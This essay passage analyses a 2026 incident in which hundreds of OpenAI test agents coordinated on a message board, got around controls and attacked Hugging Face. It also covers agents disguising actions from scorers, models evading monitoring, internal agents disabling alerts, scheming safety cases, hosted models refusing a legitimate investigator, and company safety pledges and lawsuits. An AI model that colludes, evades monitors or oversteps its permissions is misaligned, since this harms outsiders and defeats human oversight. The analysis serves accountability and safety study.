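OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) describes the company's changes. OpenAI is separating tests more strictly from the internet and from one another. It now requires automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in this kind of training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop and report when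 a task is impossible. It had paused some training while it made these changes, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

### A warning shot, and perhaps the last clear one

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" because agents got around technical controls, worked together without permission and took dangerous actions that no person had directed. Toner (2026) wrote in Fortune that developers had long expected such an incident, and *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new. The hack still changed the debate because a company had to explain a real break-in that had a victim.

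The incident is evidence that dangerous faults do not always stay hidden. OpenAI's staff saw signs of this one about seven weeks before they understood it. The agents discussed what they were doing in readable language, and some wrote that it was unauthorised. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company was already monitoring many other training runs and most of its internal coding agents in this way. Its main failures were that it did not monitor these tests or act on the signs staff had seen.

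Future warnings may be harder to recognize. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. These were small, fairly obvious trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer rather than people, but the same method would also mislead a person reading the record. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, is better than its predecessors at avoiding monitoring.

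Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, fears that the world may not get another warning this clear. In the cases made public six months earlier, a single agent had typically changed a test or looked up an answer. This time, hundreds cooperated for days, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden more if they had been trying to deceive human investigators. In late August she expected that within about six months, agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. A more careful group might leave less evidence, and a company might keep quiet about what it found.

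She also felt that the incident was more than halfway from earlier cheating to an AI takeover. This is an experienced investigator's impression, and no scale exists to measure it, but her argument about concealment doesn't depend on that impression.

Amodei worries more about what the same behaviour could do if agents were more capable. The agents attacked outsiders without being told to. The economic damage was small and nobody was hurt, but he doesn't think this was because the agents were well aligned. In September he wrote that in 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for that forecast, but it is reasonable to expect more damage if abilities improve faster than alignment.

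His forecast allows a rough test of whether gradual progress leaves enough time to correct problems. OpenAI took 106 days to get from the agents' first message to its published list of changes. At that rate, a developer could complete one round of correction in six months and three in a year. Only 37 of those days came after OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. A developer that understood each problem at once could therefore complete almost five rounds in six months and almost ten in a year. Both estimates are generous, since OpenAI had not finished all the changes by late August, but they suggest that noticing problems sooner would save more time than repairing them faster.

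A group of AI agents can also gain abilities suddenly even when individual models improve gradually. One agent started the main message board, and more than 50 had joined within a few hours. METR concluded that the group achieved things its members probably could not have achieved alone. A developer that tests each new model only on its own might therefore miss a jump in what many copies can do together.

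OpenAI also learned from the incident that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in ways it had not intended. In a new test, adding the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT made attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely in some cases. That is a large improvement, but running many agents could undo part of it, since one agent was enough to start the message board. If 1 percent of agents behaved this way without the extra protection, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 10,000, or about three in a test with 30,000 agents.

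Wentworth's story about the executive applies to these repairs too. If OpenAI punishes every kind of cheating its monitors detect, it may teach models to cheat in ways the monitors miss. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' written reasoning, which should reduce this risk. OpenAI could reduce it further by keeping some tests entirely separate from training.

AI helped the defenders, but not in the way OpenAI's setup required. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried hosted commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

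Among OpenAI's agents, by contrast, cooperation spread quickly. Of 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent joined in. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. This only weakly supports using copies of one model to keep each other in check. Hugging Face had a better defence because it ran a different system and had its own reasons to look for intruders.

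### How much one incident can establish

OpenAI's agents organised an attack that nobody had requested, and the company's controls failed to contain them. This proves that such a failure is possible, but we can't tell from one incident how often it would happen. OpenAI's technical report calls it "an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, unusual persistence and messages that drew other agents away from their work. Amodei points out that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own, so the problem is hard to dismiss as peculiar to OpenAI, though the exact combination in the OpenAI incident may still be rare.

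Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about systems that people couldn't stop. In this incident people stopped the agents and OpenAI got a second attempt, so it neither confirms nor refutes the argument. The incident is better evidence about how a leading developer behaves when it sees early signs of danger. OpenAI saw several and continued testing, which should worry anyone who expects developers to respond well to subtler signs.

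METR's investigation also had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, which ended on 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators spent six days at the company, couldn't run the main model themselves and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

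METR was satisfied with OpenAI's cooperation and took no payment, but a commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access and independence that American air accident investigators have. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a more thorough inquiry would benefit from removing parts of a model's training data to see how its behaviour changes. This could help show whether OpenAI has fixed the cause or only the behaviour it noticed.

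### Harm before release

OpenAI never intended to release the model that harmed Hugging Face. Gradual release couldn't have prevented the harm, because it happened during a test. In the earlier worked example, the only loss from a year of testing was the benefit society would have had from using the system sooner. Once a model can attack other people's computers, testing it can also harm outsiders, so tests need some of the protections that developers usually save for release.

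In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus complains that developers are dealing with AI's problems through "afterthought, rather than forethought". Here, forethought would have meant switching on monitoring that OpenAI already used elsewhere. This would have been a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the test, which the company needed to decide what safeguards its models should have.

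The public also can't learn directly from systems it never sees. Outside researchers could not try the prototype, and users could not report odd behavior. People learned about the prototype because Hugging Face detected an attack and described it publicly, and OpenAI then admitted responsibility. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, its rivals and regulators might have learned much less. As with the company's long-running model, staff could find faults by using it internally, but everyone else depended on OpenAI to describe them.

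### Keeping the strongest models inside

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be made public safely. Some also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it.

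One proposal is for AI companies to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. The companies would still sell products based on the models to businesses and scientists. Criminals would find it harder to misuse the models, and a developer could stop using one without taking it away from customers who depended on it. The public could also benefit from the results. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and other mathematicians can use the proof without having the model.

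In August, Anthropic had no plans to release an internal system called "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than its best public models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But it was not slowing its AI development generally at that time, and a company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to build a stronger one.

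Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. The attack on Hugging Face supports this. Some of the people Mills interviewed would go further and stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits before safety. That risk remains when a model stays internal, because the model can still make its owner money.

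If companies keep several generations of models to themselves, progress that was gradual inside them will look sudden to everyone else. A government that knows only about public models might have to respond to an attack by a model three generations ahead of them. This would undermine OpenAI's reason for gradual release, which is that society needs time to adjust to each level of ability. Regular reports and outside inspection could narrow the gap, but a hospital or school can't learn from a written description what it would learn by using a model.

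Whether to keep a model internal should therefore depend on what makes it dangerous. Withholding it removes much of the risk if the main danger is misuse by customers, but much less if the model might attack other systems during a test. The developer's own staff are best placed to notice such an attack.

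## What responsible development requires and what developers have done

Before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had seen them misbehaving and let the tests continue. Someone who calls this irresponsible might mean that OpenAI hadn't shown the tests were safe, that it took less care than a sensible company would, that it ran a risky experiment badly, or that it broke its own promises. A developer can meet one of these standards while failing another.

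### Four standards of responsibility

Precaution puts the burden of proof on the developer. In the mild version that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In the stronger version, developers must show that a technology is safe enough before they introduce it, as drug companies must with new medicines. Developers can't yet show this for frontier models, so a strict reading would block almost every release. A workable version has to demand more proof for worse harms, and somebody has to decide how much proof each level of harm requires.

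Reasonable care is the standard of negligence law. Courts ask what a sensible person in the developer's position would have done about risks they could foresee. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A person is negligent if they leave out a precaution when

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that monitoring a test costs $1 million and would prevent a break-in that has a 5 percent chance of happening and would cost $100 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so a company that skips the monitoring is negligent. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Hand also ruled that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care, so a company can't excuse itself just by showing that its rivals are equally lax. But courts mostly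 apply this standard after someone has been hurt, so it is little use against a harm that nobody could compensate.

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, argues that introducing a technology is an experiment on society, because people can't know all of its effects until society uses it. His paper *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) adapts the principles of medical ethics into 16 conditions for running such an experiment responsibly. Several are about safety. There should be no other reasonable way to learn about the risks, and the people in charge should contain and monitor them, scale up deliberately, avoid locking society into the technology, and be able and willing to stop. Others are about consent. The people affected should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate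 body should approve it. Most of the rest are about fairness, such as extra protection for vulnerable people and compensation for irreversible harm.

Van de Poel's standard is the closest to the case for iterative deployment, since both rely on learning from real use. Developers have adopted many of his safety conditions but few of his conditions on consent.

The easiest standard to check is whether a developer keeps its published commitments. It is also the easiest to meet, because the developer writes the commitments and can rewrite them. It can even make more careful companies look worse, because only companies that make commitments can break them.

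Two of OpenAI's 2025 releases show how far these standards can diverge: the April update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models published in August after OpenAI tested whether the larger one could be made dangerous.

| Standard | GPT-4o update | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | Fails. Testers had doubts, and nobody had to answer them before launch | Passes a moderate version, since OpenAI tested for the worst it could foresee; fails a strict one |
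| Reasonable care | Probably fails. OpenAI knew about sycophancy and could have tested for it cheaply | Probably passes |
| Responsible experimentation | Mixed. OpenAI could and did withdraw the update, but it reached all users in two days without notice | Fails on containment and the power to stop |
| Own commitments | Largely passes. OpenAI's launch rules did not require a sycophancy test | Passes |

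OpenAI prepared much more carefully for gpt-oss than for the GPT-4o update, but the update was the only one of the two it could withdraw. Which release was more responsible therefore depends on whether preparation or the ability to withdraw a model matters more. Preparation seems the better guide for a model whose worst misuse is mild. The ability to withdraw a model matters more as the possible harm grows, because the developer's tests are more likely to have missed something it would badly want to undo.

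### Safety cases

A developer that accepts the burden of proof needs a way to meet it. Engineers in other industries use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted it.

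A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones until each rests on something people can check. For example, a developer might claim that an AI agent can't attack outsiders during a test. It might argue that the test computers have no connection to the internet and that a monitor would stop the agent if it found one. The evidence would include network records and the results of an outside team's attempts to get out. This structure lets a critic identify exactly which step fails, and in OpenAI's test both steps would have failed.

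Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches of them. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, think most of this work uses the name without following the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing a system and revise it for as long as the system is in use. AI researchers tend to write theirs after the model exists and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers also run tests, but passengers are safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout the design. Without such decisions, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve what the company already planned to do.

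Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that addresses scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled people and some awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

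For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers spent about four months of combined working time on this argument. They praised it as unusually explicit, but doubted that severe harm requires much stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 bad code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both accidents happened without deception, because faulty code reached an important system and the controls didn't work. They don't prove that a scheming model would succeed, but a model with similar access might do as much damage and pass it off as a mistake.

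The reviewers also found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or explained how widely the company's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model. The safety case depended on the model lacking certain abilities, but DeepMind was trying to give its models some of those abilities, because a model that understands its situation makes a better product. Any safety case of this kind will therefore stop being valid at some point, and DeepMind did not specify what would show that this had happened. The reviewers also could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release the model or had written it only as research.

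Demanding a safety argument based on design is harder for AI than for aircraft, because training produces a model's weights and nobody chooses them one by one. But developers do choose the training data, which computers the model can reach, what it may do without permission and who monitors it. The experiment in *Deep Ignorance* provides a design argument, because filtering the training data gives a reason beyond a failed test to expect that a model doesn't know something. Developers could write a fairly traditional safety case for a model's surroundings long before they can write one for the model itself.

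### The AI Safety Index

The best-known attempt to compare companies' conduct is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They used public documents, news reports, outside test results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The panel included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, the Oxford governance researcher who had doubted that OpenAI's releases would be gradual enough.

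| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Winter 2025 grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F |

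Safety practices differ widely between companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish detailed safety frameworks and let outsiders test their models. Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, has not published a framework, although it promised to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. DeepSeek, which made no such promise, has not published one either.

These grades are informed opinions, and the method behind them has limits. The Future of Life Institute could not verify what companies reported about themselves and had to assume it was true. It set no weights for the indicators, and it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, so a secretive company may score worse than its safety work deserves, though secrecy about safety is also a fault. The evidence ends on 3 June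 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

The institute also campaigns, and in October 2025 it organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company endorsed that call and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company that wants to build superintelligence would do badly on the first, however careful it was. The existential safety grades depend partly on similar judgments, but leaving that area out would raise the top three companies' averages by only 0.2 to 0.3 points and not change their order. The ranking is probably more reliable than the absolute grades.

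### Late reports and shorter tests

Companies' promises about publishing safety information offer a more exact test. In 2023 several developers, including Google and OpenAI, told the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public models, including the results of safety tests. In 2025 some reports came late or not at all:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and soon opened it to free users, but published the first safety document, a short model card, on 16 April. Google said that the first version was experimental and that documents would follow when the model became generally available.
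- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the ground that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities before launch.

Google's reason is the weakest of the three, because free users face the same risks whether or not a company calls a model experimental. OpenAI's is reasonable in principle, since a weaker model adds little to the dangers its developer has already examined. But the developer also decides which of its models count as frontier. xAI may well have done the tests, but in July customers could not see the results and had to trust the company.

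OpenAI also shortened its testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that staff and outside groups sometimes had only days to examine new models, whereas OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4 before its release. The company replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation can justify some of the reduction, because automated tests take less time. It is less useful for catching faults that people notice before any test measures them, as happened with GPT-4o two weeks later. OpenAI had never promised a minimum testing period, so the reduction did not break a commitment.

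### Rewritten safety policies

OpenAI changed its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in the same month. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This comes with conditions that news reports often left out. OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

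The clause has some logic, because it applies the marginal-risk argument that people make for open weights. But OpenAI's release would still add some risk after a rival's, especially when OpenAI has far more users. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. If every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one would strongly influence how careful the others were.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, the company had promised to pause the training or deployment of more capable models if its safety measures were not ready for them. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves many of the strictest safeguards into the second group. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it was leading the race and thought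 the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company slightly behind a competitor could therefore continue development despite seeing the same risk.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it did not make sense to accept limits alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. In place of the old promise, it committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving safety, with outside review in some cases.

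Kaplan may be right about the consequences, but he could have made the same argument in 2023, when Anthropic made its promise. A promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, which is usually when competitors are close. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, makes a different criticism in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She thinks the policy always focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from current systems, and that the company is now dropping a "veneer of safety".

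The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause, which its reviewers called a "moving goalpost". Russell wrote on the Institute's page for the Index that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. OpenAI's clause does not go that far, since it rules out an adjustment that meaningfully raises the overall risk. But he is right that the companies have made their promises easier to escape. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything lasting.

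### Disclosure and outside evaluators

Developers have also done things a purely cynical company would not. OpenAI published an unflattering account of the GPT-4o update, described how its long-running model evaded controls, and let outside investigators report on the attack on Hugging Face. Zvi Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of AI companies, was initially sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the 186-page August edition disclosed alarming facts the company could have kept to itself. He says his assessment holds only if Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst.

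Conduct that costs a company money is better evidence of its intentions. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because it objected to domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The institute's reviewers also criticised Anthropic's other military work, including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the model had been used, but that a human had made the final decision. Nobody has publicly established what part, if any, the model played. A company can follow its own rules and still not know whether its product contributed to a disaster.

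With disclosure, the company still chooses what to reveal. One remedy is to place evaluators inside the company, where they can see unreleased models, internal messages and decisions as they happen. METR's investigators had nearly this level of access at OpenAI, but only after the harm was done. In October, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) still called the effort to arrange embedded evaluators a "quest". In November, Amodei proposed that the law require them at frontier laboratories.

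Nuclear power offers a model for embedding evaluators in AI laboratories. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant and limits how long they stay, so that they don't grow too close to the operator. They work for the government, and the operator can't send them away. An evaluator who needs a laboratory's goodwill for access is in a weaker position, even if the laboratory doesn't pay them, because it might not invite them back after a harsh report. An embedded evaluator would have been most valuable at OpenAI in late May 2026, when staff first saw agents using the message board and somebody needed to ask what else the agents were doing.

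### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He claims the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and is a public nuisance, which roughly means that it unreasonably endangers the public. The complaint makes three main accusations.

Bonta first accuses OpenAI of recklessness. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. He also objects that OpenAI tests models without safeguards that it uses in its products. Second, he accuses the company of deceiving the public about its safety. Third, he alleges that it obstructed his investigation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*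 (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but would not give details of them all. It allegedly answered subpoenas with blog posts, a little other public information and redacted messages.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaving agents (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

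No court has ruled on this. On the published facts, the charge of recklessness looks fairly strong, because OpenAI had early warnings and did not apply its existing monitoring to these tests. Leaving out safeguards is a weaker complaint by itself, since a developer can't measure a model's full ability with them on. OpenAI's mistake was to remove them without making the surroundings safer. Its point about other laboratories is relevant to whether California is treating it fairly, but Hand's tugboat ruling suggests that the same point would be a poor defence to negligence.

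The accusation of secrecy is harder to judge. OpenAI published more about this attack than companies usually publish about a security failure, but it may still have withheld most of the other 80 incidents, which might range from trivial to serious. Bonta also points out that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That disclosure supports his argument about danger but weakens the one about secrecy.

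Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them, return money that people lost, and pay penalties of $2,500 for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if a court counted each person the company misled. The order to change its practices probably matters most, because it could turn a voluntary safeguard into a legal duty.

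At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users when Florida filed its suit in June. Florida's suit relies more directly on reasonable care. It includes claims of negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. If that succeeded, executives would have a reason to take care that would remain even if their company went bankrupt.

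### The MisAnthropic Statement

Two days after California sued, a group of scientists, writers and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that Anthropic, the company with the highest grade in the Index, "is not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors and employees, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

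The Center for AI Safety led the effort and timed it for the eve of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the sale raised more than $81 billion, a record, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. It also reported that the effort had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), called them a "rare coalition". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that they included Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" became a leading voice for building AI faster. Nate Soares, who wants AI development halted, signed too. The signatories disagreed widely about what AI companies should do, but agreed that Anthropic was misdescribing itself.

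Some signatories have other interests in the dispute. Hendrycks has advised xAI, a competitor, and Wolf's company depends on open models, which Anthropic does not publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) promoted the same criticism. The institute's founder and president signed, as did David Krueger, a member of the Index's panel. This makes the institute look less neutral as a grader, although any hostility did not stop its panel from ranking Anthropic first four months earlier.

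The charges vary in strength:

- Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, but not quietly. It published the new policy and explained it to a national magazine.
- Anthropic is trying to build very powerful AI while warning against it. Its standing answer is that others would build it anyway, and that a careful company at the frontier can influence rivals and governments. That answer is consistent, but it would justify almost any risk that a competitor was also taking.
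- The evidence on lobbying is mixed. Mowshowitz judged that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was stronger in some ways than a rival proposal and weaker in others. He was not convinced that it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

The two sides mean different things by "safe," the most important word in the statement. Anthropic's defenders usually mean that it is safer than its competitors, and the Index supports that claim. The signatories mean that Anthropic is safe enough to build what it is building, and no developer has shown that about itself. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available and still not be good enough.

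### Who agreed to the experiment

California's complaint is also a moral one. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). AI developers have asked almost nobody for consent, which doctors must get before testing a drug on people.

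The usual reply, that users choose the product, is stronger in some cases than in others. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week because they find them helpful, and they can stop. The reply is a good one for an adult who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes and asks it for a recipe. It is weaker when the user is 14, when the company changes the product without notice, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or when the developer hasn't discovered a risk, since users can hardly consent to it.

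The reply does not work for people who never used the product. The women whose photographs Grok altered had not asked it for anything, and some of them may never have opened it. Hugging Face did not choose to be part of OpenAI's test. Volunteers who maintain free software must now deal with thousands of reported flaws, and hospitals have to replace their encryption sooner than they planned. Pupils use whatever their school buys. If the worst fears about superintelligence are right, everyone belongs in this group.

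Societies let people impose some risks on strangers without asking each one. Drivers don't need permission from every pedestrian they pass, and a rule that required everyone's consent would let one person stop any technology. Withholding AI also affects people who had no say, such as a patient who dies before researchers find a cure. Van de Poel recognises that individual consent is often impractical, so he relies on approval by a democratically legitimate body, along with information, influence and a fair distribution of harms and benefits. Drivers may impose a risk on pedestrians because elected governments set speed limits, test drivers and require insurance.

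AI has little of this so far. The public can see system cards and some incident reports, but it has almost no influence over when a company takes the next step, and bystanders can't withdraw. Governments have occasionally intervened. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department used export controls, a national security power, to order Anthropic to suspend the model, according to the Future of Life Institute. The order showed that a government can stop a hosted model quickly, but it didn't give the people who bear the risks a say in whether the company should have released it.

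The consent objection is therefore strongest as a complaint about who decides and who bears the harm. A developer could answer much of it without getting everyone's consent, by accepting public rules that it can't rewrite, admitting independent inspectors, and carrying enough insurance to compensate third parties it harms.

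## Slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up

Independent inspectors and insurance would make AI developers more accountable, but they wouldn't give anyone more time to understand a model before the next one arrives. The case for caution assumes that developers can take this time. There is now some evidence on whether they can, because in the second half of 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown, and both companies held back some of their own work.

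Pacing slows capability gains without halting development. In his September essay, Amodei calls for companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and for outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

A pause, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project wants, would go further and stop development for a time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for stopping AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. A ban, such as the halt that MIRI wants, has no planned end. Delaying a model's release may not slow capability gains at all, because the developer can keep using the model internally.

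### What developers would do with the time

People proposed slowing down in 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT. Amodei thinks this made little sense because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and had little ability to deceive or hack. He writes that trying to solve alignment by studying them was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

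Current models have the faults that worry safety researchers, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Researchers can now change how they train such a model and see whether the faulty behaviour goes away. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time to improve alignment.

This agrees with the economics of waiting, in which a delay is only as valuable as what people learn or build during it. But Amodei's argument is mostly about alignment research, and other work also needed time in 2023. European standards bodies were about to fall behind on the AI Act, and most organisations had barely begun to replace their encryption. An extra year would have helped both, even if researchers had learned nothing from the models available then.

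### What the proposals would limit

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several frontier companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It launched with 1,134 signatories (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and now has 1,171, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories believe that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control.

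Companies and countries are under heavy pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They did not ask for an immediate one. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic signed, which is consistent with his earlier objection to limits that competitors do not share.

Amodei's September plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He notes that some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

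In November, Amodei outlined a law that would put much of this into effect. Its most specific limit is on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Companies already do this to some extent, for example when a model writes code to filter data. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme version, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait.

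OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting how capable AI models become. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a ceiling and promise not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

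| Proposal | What it would limit | What would lift the limit | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet; it requests tools for pacing automated AI development | Not specified | Not specified; the US government would support an international effort |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a much stronger model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | A government agency |
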